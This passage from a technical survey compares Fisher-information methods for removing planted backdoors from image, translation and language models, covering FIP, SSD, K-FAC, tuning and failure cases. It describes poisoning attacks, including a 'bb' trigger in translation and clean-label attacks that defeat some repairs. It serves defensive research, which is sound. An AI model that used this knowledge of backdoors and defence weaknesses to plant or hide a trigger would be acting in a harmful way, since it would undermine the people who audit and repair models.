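| Dataset | Weights in the last layer | Full matrix for that layer | NGF running time (seconds) |
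|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,120 | 105 MB | 38.3 |
| GTSRB | 22,016 | 1.9 GB | 47.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 409,600 | 671 GB | 374.2 |
| ImageNet | 2,048,000 | 17 TB | 1,681.4 |

All four tests ran on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The last two matrices don't fit in that memory, so the implementation must have used some shortcut that isn't in the published algorithm.

The update can be computed exactly without building the full Fisher matrix, because a Fisher matrix averaged over n clean examples contains only n independent directions. Once a small constant is added to make the matrix invertible, the update depends only on the inner products between the examples' gradients, which form an n × n table. This table takes 1 MB for 500 CIFAR-10 images and 5.9 GB for the 38,400 clean images in the ImageNet test.

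Karim and colleagues also applied NGF to all layers of the CIFAR-10 network, which would require the 500 TB matrix without a shortcut. This took 173.2 seconds instead of 38.3. Average ASR over seven attacks fell from 4.5 to 3.7 per cent, mostly because ASR for the composite attack fell from 24.60 to 19.86 per cent.

### Between the diagonal and the full matrix

A block-diagonal Fisher keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer and ignores those between layers. The block for a large layer still takes too much memory. Karim and colleagues give the example of a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 5 × 5 filters. Its weight matrix has 256 rows and 3,200 columns, or 819,200 weights, so its Fisher block would take 2.7 TB.

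Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) compresses each block into two small matrices. Suppose that a layer computes y = Wx, and let e be the derivatives of log p with respect to the outputs y. The derivative for the weight W_ij is then eᵢxⱼ, and the Fisher entry for the weights W_ij and W_kl is

E[eᵢeₖ xⱼxₗ] ≈ E[eᵢeₖ] · E[xⱼxₗ].

The left side needs a value for every pair of weights, while the right side needs only one table for pairs of outputs and one for pairs of inputs. For a convolutional layer, x is one patch of the image, and the approximation needs further assumptions because the same weights process many patches.

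| Approximation for the 256 × 3,200 layer | Values stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 819,200 | 3.3 MB |
| Kronecker-factored | 10.3 million | 41 MB |
| Full block | 671 billion | 2.7 TB |

For a square weight matrix, K-FAC stores only twice as many values as the diagonal. Computing the inverse also takes much less computation, because inverting the two small matrices separately gives the inverse of the whole approximation. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) uses K-FAC to estimate the Fisher of a weight matrix from a small batch of data, then trains the model along the directions with the lowest Fisher values.

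The extra values can matter when repairing a backdoor. In the earlier example with two parameters, the diagonal penalty discouraged the change (−1, +1), which would have removed the backdoor harmlessly. Suppose both weights feed the same neuron and their inputs are equal on every clean example. All the entries in the input table are then equal, so K-FAC correctly gives this change a penalty of zero.

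K-FAC can also make errors that the diagonal doesn't. If a weight's input is 2 and its output derivative is 0 on one example, and the input is 0 and the derivative is 2 on another, the true score is zero. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared derivative and gets 2 × 2 = 4. Like the diagonal, it can't distinguish trigger weights from idle ones using clean data.

### Counting gradients

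A single Fisher estimate takes one gradient per clean example if the defender uses the label in the data or samples one from the network's predictions. For FIP on CIFAR-10, this means 500 gradients, compared with 25,000 for the 50 epochs of fine-tuning that follow. On ImageNet, the clean set has 38,400 images and fine-tuning lasts only two epochs, so the estimate takes half as many gradients as the fine-tuning.

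Fine-purifying averages curvature at nine points between the pre-trained and suspect weights, which takes nine times as much computation as using one point. With eight examples in each of two classes, this is still only 144 gradients. The defender can add each estimate to a running total, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of points.

Training with Adam already produces something close to a diagonal Fisher, because Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses this average in EWC instead of a separate Fisher estimate. EWC worked significantly better with either one than with a penalty that treats all parameters equally. But published models often come without their optimiser state, and a backdoored model's state would include gradients from the poisoned examples. A defender could use the average from their own fine-tuning on the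 clean set, though this would describe the weights during the repair instead of before it.

Minimising Tr(F) costs more than measuring it. The trace is the average of ‖g‖², where g is an example's gradient, and the gradient of this quantity is

∇‖g‖² = 2Sg,

where S is the matrix of second derivatives of log p. Software can compute the product Sg without forming S, by differentiating through the first gradient calculation. It has to keep the intermediate results of that calculation in memory.

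FIP saves computing time by including the trace penalty only at every tenth step. Even so, Karim and colleagues report that the fast version takes 20.8 seconds with the penalty and 14.4 without it. If the trace steps account for the whole difference, each one adds over four times the duration of an ordinary step. Using the penalty at every step would then bring the total to about 78 seconds.

### Why sampling costs more

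Sampling from a posterior takes many steps and requires storing many sets of weights. The simple MCMC method described earlier calculates the likelihood of all the training data at every step. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 steps would take 10,000 passes through 50,000 images, compared with the 250 epochs that Karim and colleagues used to train their networks.

Those steps also provide less information than their number suggests. Each one changes the weights only slightly, so neighbouring samples are almost copies of each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give an equally accurate average:

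N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρₖ is the correlation between samples k steps apart. If this correlation shrinks by 1 per cent with each step, the denominator is 199, and 10,000 steps are worth about 50 independent samples. A developer can save memory by storing only every 200th sample, but still has to compute all the steps.

Reweighting the stored samples to delete data reduces the effective number again. If the samples have weights wₛ, then

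N_eff = (∑ wₛ)² / ∑ wₛ².

Four samples with equal weights count as four. If one has 97 per cent of the weight and the others have 1 per cent each, the four together count as 1.06.

This formula shows how much flattening the posterior helps. In the earlier Gaussian example, deleting the poisoned data moved the mean from 1 to 0 and lowered the precision from 10 to 6. Getting one effective sample would take about 14 trillion stored samples from the original posterior, but about three from the flattened posterior with a precision of 1.

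If ten independent parameters all had to move this way, one effective sample would take about 88,000 flattened samples. For 100 parameters, the number has 50 digits. Langevin unlearning avoids the storage problem by keeping only the current set of weights, but it needs many noisy training steps.

### The fast version of FIP

FIP's fast variant reduces the number of values that the repair can change. It has three steps:

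1. Use singular value decomposition to write each weight matrix as W = ∑ σₖuₖvₖᵀ. Each term detects one input pattern, vₖ, and responds with one output pattern, uₖ. The singular value σₖ sets the strength of the response.
2. Freeze all the patterns uₖ and vₖ.
3. Fine-tune only the singular values with FIP's usual objective, setting any that would become negative to zero.

The 256 × 3,200 layer has 256 singular values, so the repair adjusts 256 numbers instead of 819,200. Storage for the layer's gradients, optimiser averages and Fisher scores can shrink by the same factor of 3,200. The frozen singular vectors must still be stored, and together they take slightly more space than the original matrix.

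On CIFAR-10, the fast version took 20.8 seconds on average and full FIP took 91.7 seconds. The 20.8 seconds exclude the decomposition, which took another 3.63 seconds for a ResNet18. With the decomposition included, the fast version was 3.8 times as fast as full FIP. The speedup is far smaller than the reduction in tunable values because each clean image still has to pass through the whole network.

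The repair is fast, but it can only strengthen, weaken or switch off existing patterns. It can't rotate them, connect an input pattern to a different output pattern, or make a layer respond to inputs that previously had no effect on it.

This can prevent a repair that would otherwise be possible. The weights (θ₁, θ₂) = (3, 1) from the earlier example can be written as a matrix with one row. This matrix has a single singular value, so the fast version can only scale both weights by the same factor s, giving (3s, s). Clean outputs depend on the sum, 4s, so keeping them unchanged requires s = 1. The trigger's effect depends on the difference, 2s, which then stays at 2. Tuning the weights individually would allow (2, 2), which removes the backdoor and preserves the sum.

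Karim and colleagues found no such cases in their comparison. Over eight CIFAR-10 attacks, full FIP left an average ASR of 1.80 per cent and an ACC of 89.13 per cent, while the fast version did slightly better on both, at 1.52 and 89.59 per cent. However, the eight attacks didn't include the composite attack, which was the hardest for FIP to remove. FIP's result for that attack probably comes from the fast version, so it isn't clear whether tuning all the weights would have removed more of the backdoor.

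### The largest models tested

The image networks in these tests are small. Besides ResNets, Karim and colleagues tested FIP on a Vision Transformer with 21 million parameters. Against four attacks on CIFAR-10, FIP lowered ASR from at least 99.40 per cent to at most 3.63 per cent, and accuracy fell by one to two points. The BERT model that Zhang and colleagues repaired with Fine-purifying has about 110 million parameters.

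The FIP test closest to text generation is on English–German translation. The attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the training data so that strings such as "bb" in the source text made the model produce an unrelated sentence. Karim and colleagues measured the result with BLEU, which scores how closely the output matches a reference text from 0 to 100. For triggered inputs, the reference is the attacker's sentence, so a good repair lowers the score.

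| Repair | BLEU on triggered inputs | BLEU on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 27.0 |
| FIP | 3.0 | 26.6 |
| RNP (unlearning, then pruning) | 5.2 | 26.4 |
| FT-SAM | 6.1 | 26.2 |
| AWM | 8.5 | 26.8 |

FIP suppressed the attacker's sentences most completely and barely affected ordinary translation. But the defender had a clean set of hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, 10 per cent of the dataset, and fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on sentences altered by deleting or paraphrasing words. The results don't include plain fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the Fisher penalties contributed. A BLEU of 3.0 on triggered inputs also doesn't mean that the model translated them correctly. Testing that would require comparing its output with the correct translations.

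### Large language models

No published study appears to have used Fisher scores for weights to remove a backdoor from a large language model. Recent repairs use other methods. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares its repair with pruning, fine-tuning on 300 clean examples, and CROW, which trains a model to process slightly perturbed inputs consistently from layer to layer. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights to remove a single direction that represents the backdoor, but this method requires information about the trigger.

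The closest use of Fisher information is in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026). These models answer questions about images by gradually filling in masked text. The method, DiSP, uses Fisher information to score pieces of the input image rather than the model's weights. It hides the pieces that most affect the model's first prediction, which usually stops the trigger from working, and records the model's new answer. After doing this for the whole training set, it fine-tunes the model on the new answers.

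On the LLaDA-V model, DiSP lowered the attack success rate from 92.5–98.5 per cent to at most 1 per cent for three kinds of attack. Hiding random pieces instead left the rate at 88 per cent or more. The defender needs the poisoned training set but doesn't have to know which examples are poisoned. To save computing resources, Wan and colleagues estimate the scores with random probes instead of building the large matrix in the formula. The result doesn't show whether Fisher scores can find a backdoor in a language model's weights.

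Computing such scores for a large language model is feasible. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) measures Fisher information across the layers of Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 6 and 7 billion parameters, after the models have unlearned some of their training data. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) applies EWC with the empirical Fisher while training all the weights of a language model on new text.

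Several methods use the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix to make language models forget chosen text. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to adjust how far each weight moves, so that the model forgets less of what it should keep. *FIRM* (2026) is a federated method in which each participant estimates the Fisher scores on its own private data.

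Many of these methods save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small update BA that is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) combines LoRA with a diagonal Fisher information matrix computed on the data to retain, and makes the smallest updates to the weights that matter most for those data.

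Fisher scores are difficult to use with LoRA, however, because an adapter usually starts with B = 0. Changing A then has no effect on the model's output, so every parameter in A scores zero whatever the data. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) avoids this by scoring the original weights. It compares their scores on the text to forget with those on the text to keep, much as SSD does, and uses the result to choose the adapter's starting values.

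Saving memory this way may also make a backdoor harder to remove. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that fine-tuning on clean data with LoRA rarely removes backdoors from language models. They attribute this mainly to the updates being weak, with singular values far below those of the pre-trained weights, and poorly aligned with the directions that the clean task uses. Their method strengthens the updates and corrects their direction. Fast FIP avoids the problem of weak updates because it can change the large singular values directly, but it can't correct directions.

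K-FAC also works at this scale. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, criticise earlier second-order unlearning for using diagonal approximations. Their method, K-FADE, changes the weights by

θ ← θ + ηG⁻¹∇L_forget(θ),

where L_forget is the loss on the text to forget and G is a K-FAC estimate of the Fisher matrix on the text to keep. The step raises the loss on unwanted outputs as much as possible for a given change in the model's other predictions. NGF uses the same kind of rescaling, but lowers the loss on clean data instead.

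McKinney and colleagues tested K-FADE on hazardous scientific knowledge and on facts about fictitious authors, where a single step outperformed earlier methods. Further fine-tuning weakened the unlearning, but reapplying the stored update often restored it. Their threat model includes an attacker who manipulates the training data, so a developer with examples of triggered prompts and the attacker's responses could use the same procedure against a backdoor. Neither benchmark contains a trigger.

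## Choosing the weights and keeping the repair stable

Every repair has at least one setting that trades removing the backdoor against preserving normal behaviour. The defender usually has to choose these settings without a trigger to test the result on. The scores used in the repair are noisy when the clean set is small, and some of the formulas break down when a score is close to zero.

### What each setting does at its extremes

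FIP's two settings are η_F, which multiplies the trace penalty, and η_r, which multiplies the EWC penalty. Fine-purifying's setting is ρ, the share of parameters that the defender assumes to be clean. SSD has a selection threshold, α, and a shrinking factor, λ.

| Setting | Very low | Very high |
|---|---|---|
| η_F (FIP) | nothing pushes the network towards a flatter region | flattening outweighs the clean loss, and accuracy falls |
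| η_r (FIP) | only the clean loss protects normal behaviour | weights with non-zero scores hardly move, including those the trigger uses |
| ρ (Fine-purifying) | every parameter returns to its pre-trained value | every parameter keeps its suspect value, which leaves plain fine-tuning |
| α (SSD) | more weights shrink, until α falls to λ | no weights shrink |
| λ (SSD) | selected weights become zero | selected weights keep their values |

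The EWC penalty protects everything a high-scoring weight does, including its part in the backdoor. Suppose that a repair pushes three weights from 1 towards 0, as in the earlier worked example. Each weight ends at η_rF/(1 + η_rF):

| η_r | Clean weight (F = 4) | Shared weight (F = 0.1) | Trigger weight (F = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
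| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.500 |

The weakest penalty removes the backdoor but also most of the clean weight. The strongest penalty keeps the shared weight almost intact but leaves half of the trigger weight. The middle value works well for the clean and trigger weights, but no value both preserves the shared weight's normal function and removes its part in the backdoor.

Karim and colleagues don't explain how they chose η_F and η_r. They test removing each penalty, which is equivalent to setting its weight to zero, but they report no results for stronger penalties. They do vary η_F between 0 and 0.5, but only for an attacker who uses the trace penalty while planting the backdoor.

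The same η_F can also have very different effects at different stages of a repair. For BadNets, the trace of the Hessian fell from 6,625.8 to 16.94. If Tr(F) had the same values, the penalty would start at 6.6, far above the clean loss of a well-trained network, and end at 0.017. On clean images that the network classifies confidently, Tr(F) could be much smaller than the Hessian's trace from the start.

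SSD's two settings, α and λ, are partly redundant. If λ is larger than α, weights with ratios between the two are selected but keep their values, so λ becomes the real threshold. For example, α = 10 with λ = 100 gives the same network as α = 100 with λ = 100. Because of such duplicates, only 39 of the 50 combinations Goel and colleagues tried are distinct. Schoepf and colleagues keep λ at 1 and search only for α, because λ had no significant effect in earlier tests.

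### Noise from a small clean set

A Fisher score is an average of squared gradients, so its accuracy depends on the number of examples. If a parameter's gradient follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v, its square has mean v and variance 2v². The average over n examples then has a relative standard error of √(2/n).

Heavy tails make the error larger. Many gradients are close to zero on most examples and large on a few. The general formula for the relative error is

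√((κ − 1)/n), where κ = E[g⁴]/E[g²]².

For a normal distribution, κ is 3. If a weight matters for only 1 per cent of clean images, and its gradient is normally distributed on those images and zero on the rest, κ is 300.

| Clean examples | Relative error, normal gradients | Relative error, rare feature | Chance that the rare feature's score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 547% | 90% |
| 50 | 20% | 245% | 61% |
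| 500 | 6% | 77% | 0.7% |

With 50 examples, the score for the rare feature's weight is zero in 61 per cent of cases. In the rest, it averages two and a half times the correct value.

An EWC penalty tolerates ordinary noise in the scores fairly well. With η_r = 10, the shared weight in the earlier table should end at 0.5. It ends at 0.35 if its score is 45 per cent too low, and at 0.59 if the score is 45 per cent too high. But a score of zero leaves the weight unprotected.

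Ratios are more fragile because an error in the denominator can make them very large. A score computed from ten normally distributed gradients has a 0.017 per cent chance of being less than a tenth of its true value. In a network with 11.2 million weights, this would happen to about 1,900 of them. If such a weight were equally important to clean and poisoned examples, its SSD ratio would be above 10 instead of 1, and a threshold of α = 10 would select it.

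### Where the calculations break down

The most common failure is division by a score close to zero. Fine-purifying divides squared drift by curvature, so a tiny curvature can make an idle parameter look more suspicious than one that serves the trigger. The usual remedies are a floor, which raises every score below a small constant ε to ε, and damping, which adds ε to every score. Here are the ratios for three invented parameters:

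| Parameter | Drift | Curvature | Ratio, no damping | Ratio, ε = 0.000001 | Ratio, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |
| Trigger | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 | 1,250 | 0.0025 |
| Task | 0.02 | 10⁻² | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

A small ε corrects the parameter ranking, but a large one makes all the denominators nearly equal. The method then ranks parameters by drift alone, which worked no better than random choice in the BERT and RoBERTa tests. Damping has a similar drawback in NGF, where a large constant turns natural gradient descent back into ordinary gradient descent.

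XLF's score reduces the same problem in SSD. In their simulation, Schoepf and colleagues also tried the square root and the cube of the output's length, and both produced more extreme scores than the length itself did. They changed the score instead of estimating it more accurately because better estimates take more computation and often don't improve the results.

Because the empirical Fisher vanishes when the network is confident, an EWC penalty of ordinary strength may protect almost nothing. The defender can normalise the scores, for example by dividing them by their average. This restores the penalty's overall strength, but the few examples the network gets wrong still determine which weights the penalty protects.

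Drawing labels from the network corrects the imbalance on average, but it adds noise. If the network gives one of two labels a probability of 0.999, the other comes up about once in 1,000 draws, and almost the whole score depends on those rare draws. With 500 such examples, there is a 61 per cent chance that the less likely label never comes up, and the score is then 0.000001 instead of 0.001. Using every label instead of sampling avoids this noise, but on ImageNet it takes 1,000 backward passes per image.

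A single example that the network gets wrong can also dominate a score, as in the two-label case earlier. Clipping limits how much each example can contribute, so a mislabelled image does less damage, but rare legitimate inputs also get weaker protection.

When one layer's scores are much larger than the rest, the defender can normalise each layer separately. This makes sense for a method that ranks raw scores, although it forces the repair to change weights in every layer, even those that contain no part of the backdoor. It can do harm in an EWC penalty, where rescaling a layer changes both its scores and the size of the weight changes it needs. These two effects cancel in Fδ², and normalising the scores would stop them from cancelling.

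Loss ascent fails differently, because the loss on poisoned examples can rise without limit. *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, tested nine repairs on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, including the unlearning step of ABL, which raises the loss on suspected poisoned images. For a Blended backdoor at a poison rate of 10 per cent, the network had an ASR of 99.96 per cent and an ACC of 91.53 per cent before repair. When all the suspected images were poisoned, the ABL step reduced ASR to 0.70 per cent and ACC only to 90.70 per cent. When a fifth of them were clean, ASR fell to 0.40 per cent, but ACC dropped to 53.80 per cent.

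Stopping earlier might have prevented much of this damage. When four-fifths of the suspected images were clean, which should make the repair harder, ACC was 86.80 per cent and ASR was 2.20 per cent. Aramandla found that the best number of epochs depended on how many of the suspected images were poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know exactly.

The defender can also cap the loss at the level of a random guess, about 2.3 for ten classes. The cap should apply to each example, because an average loss of 2.3 could mean that half the examples have a loss of 4.6 while the trigger still works on the other half. Clipping the gradient limits the size of each update, but the loss can still rise without limit over many updates, so the repair also needs a cap or a stopping rule.

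Gradients can explode even without deliberate loss ascent on poisoned examples. The method of Zeng and colleagues searches for changes to clean images that act like triggers, then trains the network to resist them. In 12 of Aramandla's 40 tests of this method, the gradients exploded and ACC fell to zero. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but small changes to the tuned settings brought the problem back.

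### Results with fewer clean images

Karim and colleagues tested FIP with different numbers of clean images on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor. Before the repair, ASR was 100 per cent and ACC was 92.96 per cent.

| Clean images | FIP: ASR (%) | FIP: ACC (%) | FT-SAM: ASR (%) | FT-SAM: ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.38 | 83.82 | 10.46 | 74.10 |
| 50 | 5.91 | 86.82 | 8.51 | 83.63 |
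| 100 | 4.74 | 86.90 | 7.38 | 83.71 |
| 250 | 4.61 | 87.08 | 5.16 | 84.52 |
| 350 | 2.45 | 87.74 | 4.14 | 85.80 |
| 500 | 1.86 | 89.32 | 3.74 | 86.17 |

With one image per class, FIP still removed most of the backdoor, although ACC fell by nine points. Its accuracy advantage over FT-SAM was largest with this clean set, at almost ten points. This fits the calculation that an EWC penalty can tolerate noisy scores, since FT-SAM has no such penalty. But smaller clean sets also leave less data for fine-tuning, so the results don't isolate the effect of noisy scores. They also cover only one attack, which plain fine-tuning largely removes too, and each figure is a single value with no measure of uncertainty.

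Datasets with more classes needed more images. For Tiny-ImageNet, Karim and colleagues used 5 per cent of the training data, or 25 images per class, because smaller sets seemed to reduce accuracy.

### Clean sets that don't represent normal use

The ten-image test included one image from each class. Ten CIFAR-10 images drawn at random would miss 3.5 of the ten classes on average. Fifty would miss an average of 0.05 classes, but 500 random images from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, would miss about 16 on average.

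Suppose the clean set contains no ships. The network gives "ship" a very low probability on every clean image, so the weights that produce this label have scores close to zero. Fine-tuning lowers this probability further because no clean image has that label. The repaired network might stop recognising ships, and a check on the same clean set would not detect the loss.

The result would be especially misleading if "ship" were the attacker's target. ASR would fall to zero because the network no longer gives any image that label. Overall accuracy on a test set that included ships would drop by up to ten percentage points, and checking accuracy class by class would reveal the cause.

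A clean set from another distribution causes similar problems. If all its traffic signs were photographed in daylight, weights that matter only at night would get low scores. If the photos came from a different kind of camera, the network might make more mistakes on them. Those mistakes would dominate the empirical Fisher, and fine-tuning would adapt the network to the new camera.

Karim and colleagues took their clean images from the original training set, so they tested the favourable case. They acknowledge that even such a set may not cover the whole training distribution, which can lead to overfitting and lower accuracy.

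### Choosing settings without the trigger

A defender with only clean data can measure ACC but not ASR. Choosing the settings with the highest ACC would usually mean choosing no repair. In FIP's tests, average ACC was highest before the repair, and it was higher without the trace penalty than with it.

The defender can instead set a limit on lost accuracy and use the strongest repair that stays within it. Zhang and colleagues did this for Fine-purifying, with a limit of 5 or 10 points depending on the dataset. This rule doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone, and ASR remained high on QQP.

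A budget is also hard to enforce with very few examples. Fine-purifying's tests used only 16 clean examples for a two-class task. If the true accuracy is 90 per cent, an estimate from 16 examples has a standard error of 7.5 points, larger than the 5-point budget. The defender would need about 144 examples to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, and would have to keep them out of fine-tuning.

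The defender can also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the network and choose settings that remove it, but the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove.

### Poison Trigger Neutralisation

A defender who has identified some poisoned examples can measure the backdoor directly. Goel and colleagues chose SSD's settings by giving equal weight to the drop in the share of identified poisoned examples that the model assigns the attacker's label and the change in validation accuracy.

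Schoepf and colleagues point out that some poisoned images, about one in ten in CIFAR-10, already belong to the attacker's target class. Their labels are correct, so the first measure can reach its maximum only if the repair damages the network enough to misclassify them. They suspect that this caused some of SSD's sudden accuracy losses, which reached 20 points. If the data for checking accuracy also contain undetected poison, a successful repair will lower the measured accuracy, because the network no longer predicts the attacker's labels.

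Their search, Poison Trigger Neutralisation (PTN), watches only the identified poison and stops before its attack labels disappear completely:

1. Compute every weight's importance on the training data and on the identified poison. Do this once.
2. Choose a small starting value s, based on the identified poison's share of the training data.
3. Calculate the percentile p = 100 − log(1 + 100s), and set α at that percentile of the importance ratios.
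4. Apply SSD or XLF to the original network with this α and λ = 1.
5. Measure how many identified poisoned images still get the attacker's label.
6. If the share is above 20 per cent of its original value, increase s by 10 per cent and repeat from step 3. Otherwise, keep the repaired network.

With natural logarithms, s = 0.01 gives a percentile of 99.3, so the repair would change the 0.7 per cent of weights with the highest ratios.

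The published formula for step 2 multiplies the poison's share by 25, supposedly to start safely. But a larger s makes the repair more aggressive, so the formula was probably meant to divide by 25. Division would also fit the reported average of more than 30 steps, since 34 increases of 10 per cent multiply s by about 25.

The search is fast because each step only rescales weights and tests a few images. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, XLF with PTN took 11.3 seconds on average, compared with 141.1 seconds for retraining.

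The stopping level of 20 per cent allows for the poisoned images whose labels are correct. On CIFAR-10, levels below about 10 per cent damaged the network, while levels of 50 per cent or more could leave part of the backdoor in place. In ImageNet, only about one image in 1,000 would belong to the target class by chance, so stopping at 20 per cent may end the repair too early. This could be one reason XLF healed less of the poison on ImageNet.

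PTN is also unreliable with a single identified image, because the share can only be 0 or 100 per cent. The search stops as soon as that image changes label, even if the trigger still works on others. Larger steps helped by overshooting this point. Increasing s by 1 per cent at a time healed 50.07 per cent of the poison, steps of 10 per cent healed 68.01 per cent, and doubling s healed 80.64 per cent, but the average loss of accuracy rose from 0.85 to 1.92 points.

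### Which settings depended on knowing the attack

Fine-purifying's accuracy budget uses no information about the trigger. PTN uses only the poison that the defender has identified, and Schoepf and colleagues kept its settings unchanged for new triggers, larger datasets and a Vision Transformer. Goel and colleagues also relied on identified poison but searched for new settings for every result.

Karim and colleagues used the same FIP penalty strengths for all 14 CIFAR-10 attacks, so they didn't tune them to each trigger. But they may still have chosen those strengths after seeing how well the values lowered ASR.

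Aramandla adjusted the settings for each type of attack and poison rate. Some repairs, including plain fine-tuning, could also stop once the attack success rate was low enough. A real defender couldn't do either without knowing the trigger, so these results are likely optimistic.

### The Cambridge evaluation

Even with this advantage, results varied widely. Aramandla tested SSD on four triggers: a pattern blended faintly into the image, a blended checkerboard, a change to the image's frequencies and a semi-transparent patch. There were always as many suspected images as poisoned ones, but between 0 and 80 per cent of the suspected images were clean. ASR was at least 95.52 per cent before the repair, and this table gives ASR afterwards.

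| Trigger | Poison rate | 100% of suspects poisoned | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern | 1% | 0.64 | 2.27 | 4.42 | 7.75 |
| Blended pattern | 10% | 0.43 | 1.73 | 12.35 | 17.21 |
| Checkerboard | 1% | 1.55 | 1.89 | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| Checkerboard | 10% | 17.75 | 26.64 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Frequency change | 1% | 12.22 | 62.58 | 77.40 | 77.41 |
| Frequency change | 10% | 9.80 | 20.90 | 99.97 | 100.00 |
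| Patch | 1% | 25.92 | 61.08 | 99.90 | 99.56 |
| Patch | 10% | 7.45 | 3.50 | 4.11 | 4.10 |

The checkerboard results fit the earlier calculation of SSD's ratios. When half the suspects are poisoned, a weight that responds only to the trigger has a ratio of about 50 at a poison rate of 1 per cent but only 5 at 10 per cent, which makes it much harder to distinguish from a clean weight at 10 per cent. With the patch, however, SSD works much better at the higher rate, so the ratio can't be the only factor. Differences in tuning may also matter.

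Aramandla concludes that SSD is less useful in practice because no standard threshold worked well across these settings and the defender doesn't know the type of attack.

Plain fine-tuning was just as hard to predict. With 100 clean images, it reduced the blended pattern's ASR to 15.01 per cent at a poison rate of 1 per cent but left it at 99.97 per cent at 10 per cent. Min and colleagues found the opposite, that lower poison rates made fine-tuning less effective. More clean data didn't always help. For the checkerboard at a 1 per cent poison rate, ASR rose from 47.28 per cent with 500 clean images to 66.93 per cent with 1,000.

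Each of these figures is a single value without an error estimate, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Repeated runs with fixed settings would show how much of the variation comes from random training noise rather than from the attack, the data and the tuning.

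## Comparison with other repairs and tests for hidden backdoors

Most backdoor repairs use a small clean dataset without computing Fisher scores. Some search for the most damaging change and train the network to resist it. Others make the network forget its task and track which weights change. One recent method subtracts the backdoor from the weights. Researchers have also tested whether several of these repairs leave a hidden backdoor behind.

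### Searching for the worst change

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), I-BAU (the method of Zeng and colleagues) and FT-SAM all look for a small change that raises the loss on clean images as much as possible. They then adjust the network so that the change does less harm. The difference is in what they change:

- ANP disturbs the weights and biases of whole neurons. It learns a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron that keeps the clean loss low with and without the disturbance, then removes neurons whose value falls below a threshold.
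- I-BAU alters the images. It searches for a pattern that causes mistakes when added to clean images, and trains the network to give the correct labels anyway.
- FT-SAM disturbs all the weights. At each step it moves them a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the weights it started from.

FT-SAM and FIP are both meant to flatten the loss surface, but they measure steepness differently. FT-SAM reduces the rise in average loss after a small step uphill, which is about the step length times the length of the average gradient. FIP's trace penalty instead reduces the average squared length of the gradients for individual clean examples. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, the average gradient is zero, so the rise that FT-SAM reduces is zero to first order, while the trace is 1.

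Karim and colleagues argue that the best threshold for ANP depends on the dataset and the attack, and that ANP loses accuracy when the clean set is very small. They consider the searches in ANP and I-BAU too slow. They also object that FT-SAM needs two passes through the network per step and lowers clean accuracy. In their own tests, the drop was about twice as large as with FIP.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind FT-SAM, later found a more serious weakness in ANP and I-BAU. It tested both on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, with 5 per cent of the training data as the clean set. ANP left an average ASR of 15.30 per cent, mostly because one attack, Narcissus, kept an ASR of 97.52 per cent. I-BAU left ASRs of 99.68 per cent for Narcissus and 93.62 per cent for SIG.

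Narcissus and SIG poison only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures of repairs against these attacks to entanglement, meaning that the network learns the trigger together with ordinary features of the class. ANP relies on backdoor neurons reacting differently from clean ones, and this difference shrinks when the same neurons respond to both the trigger and the ordinary features.

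### Making the network forget

SEAM (selective amnesia) first trains the network on clean images with random labels, which makes it forget both its task and the backdoor. It then trains the network on clean images with correct labels. This restores accuracy on the task but should not restore the backdoor, because the clean images contain no trigger. The defender needs enough clean data for the network to relearn the task.

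ULRL uses forgetting to locate the backdoor. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, a different team from the one that developed feature shift tuning, describe the method in four steps:

1. Record the weights of the last layer.
2. Raise the loss on the clean set until the network's accuracy is close to random guessing.
3. Measure how much each last-layer neuron's weights have changed, and mark neurons with unusually large changes as suspicious.
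4. Restore the original network, give the suspicious neurons new starting weights, and fine-tune with a penalty that pushes these weights away from their old direction.

The penalty in ULRL uses the cosine similarity between the old and new weights, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It is designed to make the new weights point in the opposite direction to the old ones.

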